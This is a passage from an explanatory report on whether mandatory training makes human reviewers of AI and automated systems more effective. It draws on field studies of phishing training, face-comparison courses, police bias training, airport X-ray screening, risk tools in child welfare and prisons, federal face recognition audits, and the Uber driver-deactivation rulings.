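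## Field studies of mandatory training for similar work

Nobody has yet run a trial of a compliance course with working AI reviewers. The closest studies are of hospital employees, staff who compare faces, police officers and airport screeners. These people did not review an AI system's recommendations during the studies, so the evidence is indirect, but most of them were real employees taking the courses their employers used.

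### Fake emails at a hospital

The yearly cybersecurity course at a large American hospital closely resembles a compliance course on AI, since it is online and mandatory and consists of videos and short quizzes. The work is less similar, because hospital employees deal with suspicious emails while doing something else, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for errors. Reviewers may therefore take their training more seriously.

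Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health in 2023 (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*). Each of 19,789 employees received one fake email a month, from a set of ten. Some announced a new vacation policy, for example, and others a traffic ticket. Employees failed if they clicked the link.

All employees had to take the yearly course, so there was no untrained group. But they had joined the hospital at different times, so when a fake email arrived, some had just finished the course and others had taken it almost a year earlier. If the course protected people for a few months, the recently trained employees should have clicked less often.

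Employees who had taken the course recently did no better than those who had taken it long ago and, if anything, did very slightly worse. The odds of clicking were multiplied by 0.998 for every 30 days since the course (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), which would lower them by about 2% over a year.

This part of the study was not randomised. New employees take the course within weeks of joining, but they may also be easier to fool with an email about hospital policy, and this could hide a benefit of the course. The comparison would also miss a permanent benefit, though Ho and colleagues consider one unlikely because in earlier research scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within four or five months.

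The hospital did randomise a second kind of training, which employees saw only if they clicked. In four groups of about 3,950 people each, those who clicked saw a page explaining that the email was a simulation and how to spot the next one. Each group's page was either static or an interactive exercise with questions, and gave either general advice or advice specific to the email. In a fifth group, those who clicked saw only an error message.

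Averaged over the ten emails, the untrained group clicked 13.8% of the time and the trained groups 12.0%. The difference, calculated from the unrounded rates, is 1.7 percentage points, or about one fewer click per 58 emails. It is statistically significant but small for an eight-month programme.

The 1.7 points measure what the hospital gained from the programme, not how much the training page helped someone who read it. About 44% of employees never clicked and so never saw any training. More than half of visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and employees confirmed finishing the material in only 24% of all visits.

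Employees who completed an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who left theirs unfinished. There was no such difference for static pages. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive exercises taught people something, because if the people who finished were simply more careful, the static pages should have shown a similar difference. But employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive exercise, and only had to reach the button at the bottom to finish a static page. Those who finished the exercises may therefore have been unusually careful to begin with, which Ho and colleagues also leave open.

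Comparing the randomly assigned groups can't show whether the exercises help. The interactive and static groups both clicked about 12% of the time, but so few people finished the exercises that even a real benefit would hardly have changed the average.

Ho and colleagues also cite a 2024 trial in which employees who received only emails warning of the consequences of failing did as well as employees who received training. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder. The San Diego data do not show whether trained employees also ignored more genuine emails, so greater suspicion of all emails could explain the whole improvement.

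The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. A message about resetting a password was clicked by 1.8% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. If the hospital had sent the vacation email before a course and the password email afterwards, it would have recorded a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. An employer that tests AI reviewers with seeded errors could make the same mistake unless it uses errors of equal difficulty before and after the course, or shows the same errors to an untrained group.

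### Courses in comparing faces

Passport officers and police staff often have to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Some of them choose from possible matches selected by facial recognition software, so they are reviewing an AI system's output. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which passport officers made mistakes in more than half of these decisions, the same rate as untrained people.

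Towler and colleagues tested whether courses improve people's ability to judge a match on their own. Their tests did not include recommendations from software, so they did not measure whether people would overrule a system that was wrong.

The researchers first reviewed eleven professional courses in face comparison, most of them run by government agencies in Australia, Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. All the courses taught facial anatomy, told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, and included practical exercises with feedback. But fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult, and only two gave any error rates. Many organisations treat attendance at such a course as evidence of competence, and courts accept training as evidence of expertise.

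The researchers then tested four of the courses. Trainees judged pairs of photographs before and after their course, and a comparison group did the same before and after unrelated or ineffective training.

| Course | Trainees | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two online courses of one hour | 60 students | 30 students | No significant gain on any of three tests |
| Half-day class | 204 staff of an Australian agency | 42 people recruited online | No significant gain on any of three tests |
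| Three-day class | 32 staff of a British police service | 20 students | Small gains on two tests with clear photographs, but none on a test resembling police casework |

The half-day class is the most relevant to employers, because the trainees were staff who had compared faces at work for an average of seven years. They took the second set of tests straight after the class, so forgetting cannot explain the lack of improvement. The study was also not too small to find a benefit, because Towler and colleagues calculate that, depending on the test, the data were 5 to 14 times as likely if the class did not improve accuracy as if it did.

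However, 93% of the trainees believed after the class that their accuracy had improved, compared with 31% of the comparison group, who had taken a course on resolving conflicts.

The three-day class did somewhat better. Its trainees improved to 93% accuracy on a standard test with good photographs. The casework test used the kind of task the class was supposed to prepare them for, pairing a clear photograph, such as a mugshot, with a poor one, such as a security camera still. After the class, trainees still got more than a quarter of these pairs wrong. They scored 72%, and the students scored 71%. With so few people and 24 pairs of photographs per test, the test could have failed to detect a gain of a few points.

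Years on the job don't seem to help either, as Towler and colleagues cite several studies in which experienced staff who make quick face comparisons were no more accurate than newer ones. Forensic examiners, who work slowly and receive mentoring and regular feedback, do outperform untrained people. Their training may be the reason, but talented people may also be more likely to become examiners. Towler and colleagues advise agencies to consider recruiting people with natural ability and combining several people's judgements.

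### Police training on implicit bias

Police training is relevant to discrimination because a disparity in an officer's decisions, like one in a recruiter's, may show only in the totals of many decisions. However, an officer on patrol does not review an AI system's output.

In February 2018 the New York City Police Department began giving its 36,000 officers a one-day course on implicit bias (stereotypes that influence people's judgement without their awareness). *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the course's effects on patrol officers. The researchers alternated daily between surveying officers before the class and surveying them after it, so they could compare the two groups' answers.

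The course moderately increased officers' knowledge of implicit bias, although many still had a limited understanding of the science. It had fairly small effects on their attitudes to discrimination and their motivation to act without prejudice. Most officers already saw discrimination as a problem before the course, which left less room for change. About 70% said they understood implicit bias better, and nearly half thought they were likely to use all five strategies they had learned for managing it.

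The researchers surveyed officers again two to 13 months after the course. By then, the officers had forgotten some of what they had learned, and 42% said they had not tried to apply the training in the previous month. Another 31% said they had tried sometimes, and 27% said frequently.

To measure what officers actually did, the researchers used a stepped-wedge trial, a design much like the one suggested earlier for recruiters. The department divided its commands, the units officers belong to, into clusters and randomly chose the order in which the clusters took the course. For most of the year, trained and untrained officers were therefore working at the same time.

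*Implicit bias training for police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024) used data on 14,471 officers to estimate whether the training changed how likely stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses and uses of force were to involve Black or Hispanic people rather than White people. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant. The journal's abstract concludes that there was "isolated and weak evidence" of an effect on behaviour, while the version in a university repository concludes that there was none. Both abstracts describe the same results, which give police departments little reason to expect the training to reduce disparities.

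The public radio station WCLK (2020) quoted Worden as crediting the training with "elevating officers' comprehension of what implicit bias is". A knowledge test at the end of the training day would have recorded that gain in comprehension but could not have shown that enforcement would stay much the same.

The course may have had an effect that the trial did not detect. In their 2020 report, Worden and colleagues point out that so many things influence police enforcement that the effect of a single day's training could easily go unnoticed. They also question whether implicit bias causes the disparities. If it does not, even an excellent course on implicit bias would not reduce them. Similarly, if a hiring disparity comes from the employer's job requirements, a course on automation bias would do little to reduce it.

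Other research on police training fits the New York results. *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers' Beliefs*, a study of 3,764 people, reports that a day-long course immediately increased US police officers' knowledge of bias, concern about it and intention to address it. *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias*, a review, concludes that recent evaluations have found at best no effect on racial disparities in officers' behaviour in the field. It argues that training is unlikely to work because people can rarely recognise an implicit bias in their own decisions. Reviewers may have the same difficulty with automation bias.

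These findings also make it harder to expect lasting benefits from the five-minute association test in the University of Washington's hiring experiment.

### Practice for airport screeners

Airport screeners are the strongest counter-example. They have a few seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag might show a weapon or a bomb. Like AI reviewers, they have to catch rare exceptions in long runs of harmless cases. But the screeners in these studies generally judged the images without a recommendation they might have to overrule. The right answer is also clearer than it often is in hiring, because whether a bag contains a gun is a matter of fact.

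Many screeners practise on a computer program called X-Ray Tutor. *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*, by Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues, describes how it works. The program displays a bag for 15 seconds, and the screener decides whether it contains a prohibited item. The screener immediately finds out whether the answer was right and can look at a photograph of any item in the bag. As screeners improve, the program shows prohibited items from less familiar angles, hides them behind other objects and uses more cluttered bags. A 20-minute session covers 150 to 300 images.

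In the performance test for this training, screeners judge 256 images, half of which contain a prohibited item. The researchers calculate the screeners' sensitivity (d′) from the answers.

The largest analysis of X-Ray Tutor, funded by the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority, covered 5,717 screeners over four years. They took the test every year and trained for varying amounts of time in between. Screeners detected guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items much better after training. The amount of training was not randomly assigned, so more motivated screeners may have practised more. The researchers reduced this problem by also following the same people from year to year, but a screener's motivation can change over that time.

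Michel and colleagues tested 97 screeners three times over about eight months of training. Sensitivity rose substantially, so the screeners had not simply become more suspicious. The gain came mainly from finding more of the prohibited items, but the researchers withheld the actual scores for security reasons, so we don't know how many more. The study also had no untrained group, so some of the improvement could have come from taking the same test three times.

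A comparison at a mid-sized European airport largely answers that objection. For six months, 209 screeners practised for about 20 minutes a week, some with X-Ray Tutor and the rest with a conventional program. The conventional program had far fewer threat images, did not show items from many angles and did not adapt to the screener. Both groups started at about the same level. The X-Ray Tutor group improved greatly, including on items that had not appeared in its training, while the other group did not improve. The airport's records of training time would have looked the same for both groups.

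*Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners* (Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter, 2007) found that screeners who trained with an adaptive program detected more test threats during their ordinary work, including kinds they had not practised on.

CASRA's *Science & Security* (2012), a newsletter from a research centre that develops tests for screeners, describes a test of visual ability for job applicants. Scores varied widely among the 284 applicants in one study, and screeners with higher scores went on to find more threats at work. Choosing the right people may therefore be as important as training them.

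European law requires screeners to pass a certification test before they start and at least every three years after that. CASRA argues that the test must count both detected threats and false alarms. The EU's AI Act prescribes no comparable test for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

Much of this research comes from one group. Adrian Schwaninger co-wrote several of the studies and helped develop the test they use, and CASRA conducts certification tests for the Swiss authorities. More studies by independent researchers would strengthen the case.

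### Fictional threats in real bags

Airports measure how well screeners detect threats on the job through threat image projection, the most developed form of seeded errors. Software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. The system records which fictional threats each screener finds or misses, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many.

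The fictional threats also give screeners practice. People are worse at finding things they rarely see, and a screener might otherwise work for years without seeing a bomb. Seeded errors could give the same practice to a recruiter whose software is wrong only one time in a hundred.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether screeners' threat image projection scores reflect how well they find real threats. They analysed almost 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

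Screeners caught 79% of the real items in covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to catching about 85% of real items instead of 79%. Earlier evidence was more mixed, as Buser and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation of 0.31 between fictional-threat scores and covert test results in one data set and none in another.

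Seeded errors can therefore measure real performance, but rating one person takes many of them. Buser and colleagues calculated how reliable screeners' scores were. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and the rest is chance. Reaching 0.7 took about 100 fictional threats per person when the threats were reasonably hard to find. Experts recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 threats on average.

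The airport added a threat to 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to check about 7,400 bags to see 214 threats. A recruiter who reviewed 100 applications a day would need 74 working days to see 214 seeded errors at the same rate. With only ten threats per person, as in the trial of recruiters suggested earlier, the reliability at this airport would have been about 0.19. That many can be enough to compare a trained group with an untrained one, but it is too few for an employer to decide which recruiter needs extra training.

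Seeded errors can also become too easy to spot. Over the four years, the screeners' average score rose above 90%, perhaps because they got better at the job, recognised the images, or both. With most screeners scoring near the top, it was harder to tell from their scores who was best. In the final six months, it took 189 threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, about twice as many as at the start. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, and an employer would also have to keep writing new test applications.

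Screeners found fictional threats more often than real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. One likely reason is that some fictional threats look artificial. Screeners at another airport considered about a third of the fictional threats unrealistic. A recruiter might notice that an application planted as a test reads differently from the others.

The scores at this airport are only catch rates. The system did not measure false alarms by individual screeners, partly because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid. Some other systems also measure false alarms by inserting complete images of harmless bags.

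### Comparing the programmes

The table compares the programmes by five features that might explain why screeners improved.

| | Yearly security course | Page after a phishing click | Short face courses | Police bias course | X-ray training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on realistic material | Videos and quizzes | One fake email a month | Some exercises | Mainly knowledge and strategies | 150 to 300 images per session |
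| Feedback | On the quiz at most | Only after a click | During exercises | From some supervisors | After every image |
| Repetition | Yearly | After each click | A single session | A single day | About weekly |
| Test resembling the job | No | Yes | Attendance is often enough | No | Yes |
| Measurement at work | Fake emails | Fake emails | Not in the study | Enforcement records | Fictional threats |
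| Result | No sign of a benefit | 1.7 fewer clicks per 100 emails | No significant gain | No significant change in disparities | Large gains on the test and better detection at work |

The phishing pages had all five features in some form and still achieved little, so the features alone are not enough. One obvious difference from the screener training is the amount of practice. A hospital employee received eight fake emails in eight months and could close the training page immediately. At 20 minutes a week, a screener would see roughly 4,000 to 8,000 images in six months and receive feedback on all of them. The face courses also included exercises and feedback, but the short ones lasted half a day at most.

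The tasks also differ, so the table cannot show which feature matters most. Screeners learn to recognise shapes, and a gun in a later bag will look much like one they have practised on. Accuracy in comparing faces may depend more on natural ability. The disparities in New York may have causes that changing how officers think would not remove. The comparison of two training programs at the European airport is more informative, because both groups had the same job and weekly practice time, and only one improved.

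Some of a recruiter's work resembles security screening. A recruiter could learn from many examples how the software misreads unfamiliar job titles, much as a screener learns what a bomb looks like from behind. Judging whether an applicant deserves an interview is less like screening, since there may be no agreed answer to give as feedback. Practice with examples and feedback might therefore help reviewers catch some errors but not others.

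At 20 minutes a week, it would also take each reviewer about 17 hours a year, far more than a short compliance course.

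## Trained reviewers in deployed systems

Outside experiments, reviewers make decisions about real prisoners, families and suspects, and employers determine how much time and discretion the reviewers have. Researchers and auditors have studied reviewers of a few deployed AI systems. These studies show directly how reviewers behave at work, but they are weak evidence of what training achieved, because employers rarely train some reviewers and leave comparable ones untrained.

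### Officials who almost always agree

Prison officials in Catalonia, Spain, use a system called RisCanvi to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an older finding that officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, and a report that only 18% of the inmates RisCanvi classified as high risk went on to reoffend. The software does not display the 18% figure, so the officials probably don't know it.

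The officials' override rate, meaning the share of all AI outputs that they reject, is not enough to establish whether they approve whatever the software suggests. Suppose an AI is right in 970 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and three reviewers each override 30 of its recommendations.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden, of 30 | Right recommendations overridden, of 970 | Right final decisions |
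|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Right half the time when overriding | 15 | 15 | 970 |
| Overrides at random | About 1 | About 29 | About 942 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 3%. The second reviewer's correct and incorrect overrides cancel out, so the decisions are exactly as accurate as the AI's. For yes-or-no decisions, review improves accuracy only if more than half the overrides are correct. An employer can check this by asking experts to reassess a sample of overridden cases without telling them what the AI or the reviewer decided.

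That sample would not include the errors the reviewer missed. To find those, the experts would also have to reassess recommendations that the reviewer accepted. Even if the reviewer had caught nothing, 200 accepted recommendations would contain only about six errors, so seeding errors is usually a more efficient way to measure the catch rate.

A low override rate is more informative when the employer knows that the AI makes many errors. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than they override outputs, so:

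catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ the AI's error rate

If the AI is wrong 3% of the time, reviewers who override 3.2% of its decisions could be catching anywhere from none to all of its errors. But with the same override rate, they can catch at most 16% of its errors if it is wrong 20% of the time.

The 18% figure for RisCanvi cannot be used as the missing error rate, because it covers only inmates classified as high risk, and those who didn't reoffend were not necessarily misclassified. An 18% risk may be well above the average, and officials may have prevented some crimes by supervising these inmates more closely.

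A single override rate can also hide differences between groups. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a 2019 working paper on Kentucky judges who used a risk score when deciding on bail. The judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. Both patterns contributed to a wider racial gap in incarceration after the tool was introduced.

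### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for the workers at its child protection hotline, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Software calculated a score from 1 to 20 using government records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject such a case.

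The county later discovered that a software fault had distorted some of the scores by entering zeros in place of real information, for instance about a family's earlier contact with child protection. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen and with what workers had done up to December 2017.

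| What the screen displayed | What it should have displayed | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | No label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |

In the middle band, workers investigated about twice as many families when the score was too low as when it was correct. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated equal shares of both groups. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

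Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They rejected 43% of the wrong labels, compared with 34% of all labels, a fairly small difference. Below the highest scores, they hardly distinguished overstated scores from correct ones.

Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to what a child needs, but later decisions suggest the workers chose well. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose score had been too low and 15% of the others.

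Scores that are too low can lead to omission errors, which none of the briefings in Skitka's experiment reduced. The hotline workers avoided many of these errors because their job required them to listen to the report and look up the family, whatever the score. They seem to have done so without noticing the tool's fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered it if the tool had displayed the information behind its scores.

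The researchers credit several features of the workplace. Workers had access to the county's records, which still contained the correct information, and had time to consult them. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it. They could disagree with the tool, though they sometimes needed approval to do so.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not vary these conditions to find out which mattered most. They also wonder whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. An employer could address that risk by having new reviewers decide cases without the AI before they start using it.

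Formal training on the AI probably explains little of the workers' success. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes earlier research in which Allegheny's call screeners had been told very little about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable and made a collaborative "game" of learning more about it. Their skill in child protection seems to have mattered more than training on the tool.

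The workers also reduced some of the tool's racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated an earlier analysis with corrected data from the county. They again found that the tool alone would have made more racially disparate decisions than the workers did. This shows that reviewers can sometimes reduce a system's bias, though a smaller disparity does not prove that each decision was right.

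### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomly selected which of 4,681 reported children would have a risk score visible to social workers. About 170 workers took part, in teams of about five that met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. The workers consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

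Children whose scores were available to the teams later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children. The teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups, so the improvement came from choosing different families to investigate.

Before the trial, the workers received training meant to keep them from relying on the score alone. In one example, a child with no record might have a low score, but state law required an investigation if the new report clearly alleged sexual abuse. In another, a child whose family had a long record would probably have a high score, but the team should not investigate if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect in the legal sense.

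These examples taught workers about a specific weakness of the tool, which never received the text of the new report. Workers would not have learned where to look from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. The lesson would also stay true after an update, unless the developers started giving the model new reports.

The same trained workers decided about both groups of children, so the trial cannot show how much the training contributed. The procedure may also have helped. Teams heard the whole report read aloud before they looked at the score, then discussed the case until they all agreed.

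The teams had only minutes for each family, which suggests that a good review doesn't always take long. But several people shared the work, typically with one looking up a set of records while another took notes. A recruiter working alone would need more time to do the same.

The results on discrimination are encouraging but less certain. In the control group, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer Black children with low scores, with no detectable increase in harm. However, only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black, and Grimon and Mills advise caution. They also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but the trial did not test the tool alone.

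### What agencies record about training

Face recognition is a rare case in which employers' training records can be examined. An investigator uploads a photograph of an unknown person, receives possible matches from the software and judges whether any of them is the right person. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers seven federal law enforcement agencies that used commercial or nonprofit face recognition services.

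From October 2019 to March 2022, the agencies with available data ran about 63,000 face recognition searches, about 60,000 of them before the agency running the search required any training in face recognition. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 staff who had accessed one of the services had taken a course. The FBI recommended that some of its staff take a 24-hour course on comparing faces but did not require it.

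Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates cross-border crime, did require training. From March 2021, its staff had to take a course of about three and a half hours on policy, the technology's limits and civil rights. In July it added an hour on using Clearview AI, a service that searches a large collection of photographs. GAO compared the training records with the search logs for the period from March 2021 to March 2022:

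| Staff | Number | Searches | Searches per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the required training first | 91 | 2,120 | 23 |
| Had not completed it first | 15 | 569 | 38 |

The agency believed that everyone with access had taken the training. In GAO's comparison, the least trained people were the heaviest users on average, which a completion rate of 86% (91 of 106) would not have shown.

The records do not show whether trained staff were better at judging the matches. GAO did not evaluate the courses' content because there were no national standards for such training, and its comparison did not cover how often either group accepted a wrong match.

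The agency may have held much of the information needed for that comparison. Its staff had to log every search with the case number and result, and put the result in the case file. Suppose later evidence had shown that trained staff pursued a wrong person after 10% of their searches and untrained staff after 15%. With 2,120 searches by trained staff and 569 by untrained staff, that five-point gap would be about three standard errors. The comparison would still be useful, although the true uncertainty would be larger because only 15 people made all the untrained searches, and they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

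In response to the audit, the FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023, and in June 2024 Homeland Security Investigations introduced an annual check that only trained staff have Clearview accounts. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire, but created a web-based course for staff who plan to use any in future. GAO therefore marked its training recommendations as implemented, and wrote that the customs agency would have "greater assurance that staff have skills and competencies".

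An agency could reach that status without showing that its staff compared faces more accurately. Towler and colleagues tested a half-day class, about as long as the main course at Homeland Security Investigations, and found no significant gain in accuracy. The courses differed in content, so this evidence is indirect, but it is a good reason to test what the new requirements achieve.

The US Marshals Service required about four hours of training and also cut the number of active accounts from 103 to three. The three account holders now run searches for their colleagues. An employer with so few reviewers can give each of them far more practice and feedback, and can test them more easily.

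### Arrests after a computer match

More recent inspections have found some problems that training could fix and others that it probably could not. In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate reported on searches that compare a suspect's image with stored photographs. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a result was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they needed to enquire further before acting on it. A short course can teach that rule, and a quiz can check whether people remember it.

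But the inspectors also found that some investigators sometimes acted on a possible match without making enough enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the result. Some users searched with blurred images or images containing several faces. An officer who knows the rules may still do these things when evidence is scarce or the caseload is heavy.

New York police ran about 26,000 face recognition searches and skipped a supervisor's check in about a third of them, according to *Biometrics* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition software. Training cannot help a supervisor catch errors in searches they never see.

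The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the case of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025 after using face recognition. Williams says he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. An officer could have noticed the eight-inch difference without a course in comparing faces, but catching the mistake required comparing the match with the description and being willing to give up the lead.

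Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating possible facial recognition matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). The outcome of a wrongful-arrest lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, may depend on how the police department trained its officers, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026). Lawsuits like this give police departments a strong reason to document their training, because the records may protect them in court even if the training does little to prevent wrongful arrests.

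### Uber's two-person reviews

A long dispute between Uber and its drivers in the Netherlands shows how little we can learn about human reviews from the procedure alone. Uber used software to detect possible fraud, then deactivated several drivers' accounts. The company told an Amsterdam court that a specialised team had investigated each case, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and that two employees had to agree before a deactivation. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention".

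According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the appeal court disagreed in April 2023 and found that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated. Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. For the fourth driver, Uber could point to a personal interview before the deactivation, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved.

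The court said the other reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in a translation by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the deactivation permanent. Such figures would have been better evidence than the protocol because they could have shown that an investigation sometimes changed the result.

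An employer that relies on its reviewers' expertise should be able to show what they examined and how often they rejected the software's fraud flags. The ruling does not establish that the three drivers were innocent or that the team was bad at detecting fraud. A careful team could have made the right decisions but kept poor records of how it reached them.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that cooperated on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings. If no one reviewed these decisions, better training for reviewers would not have improved them. The Dutch authority also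 faulted Uber for not adequately informing the drivers, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

### Time, information and freedom to disagree

Training can also add work that the employer has not allowed time for. A recruiter who spends 40 seconds on each candidate gets through 720 candidates in eight hours. If a course persuades the recruiter to spend four minutes on one candidate in ten, the same list takes 12 hours. Unless the employer hires more recruiters, extends the deadline or accepts fewer applications, the recruiter will have to give up the extra checks.

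Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the AI. In Allegheny and Colorado, workers had the new report of possible abuse, which was not part of the score. Uber's team could have gotten similar information by calling the drivers. A recruiter who sees only the match score and a summary by the same software is much less likely to find an error, even after a good course on how the software fails.

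Reviewers may decide differently depending on when they see the AI's answer. RisCanvi presents its assessment first and gives officials buttons to confirm or change it, so they never have to record their own judgement. Agudo and colleagues imitated this process in two experiments in which members of the public judged whether defendants were guilty. Wrong AI assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw the assessment before giving their own opinion. In the heart-sound trial, however, judging first did not help, so employers cannot rely on changing the order.

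Reviewers' authority to disagree depends partly on how much trouble disagreeing causes them. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" investigation, but not to investigate a family with a low score. Workers still rejected about a third of the cases labelled mandatory. They might have rejected more without the approval step. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people rejected more figures when they didn't have to type in a correction.

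An employer can also discourage overrides without forbidding them, for instance by ranking recruiters on how many candidates they process per hour. Careful recruiters then look slow, and the employer may never learn of the errors that the extra time prevented. Recruiters who want a good rating therefore have a reason to ignore the training.

Override records can help detect this kind of pressure. If the same trained reviewers override 6% of recommendations in quiet weeks and 2% in busy ones, and the applications are similar, lack of time is a more likely explanation than lack of knowledge, so repeating the course would probably do little good.

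Some financial regulators doubt that organisations should rely heavily on individual reviewers. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered retaining overall accountability more important. A bank could, for example, hold a senior manager accountable for the error rate of its lending decisions after human review. Unlike the reviewers, that manager could reduce caseloads, pay for independent checks or withdraw a faulty system.
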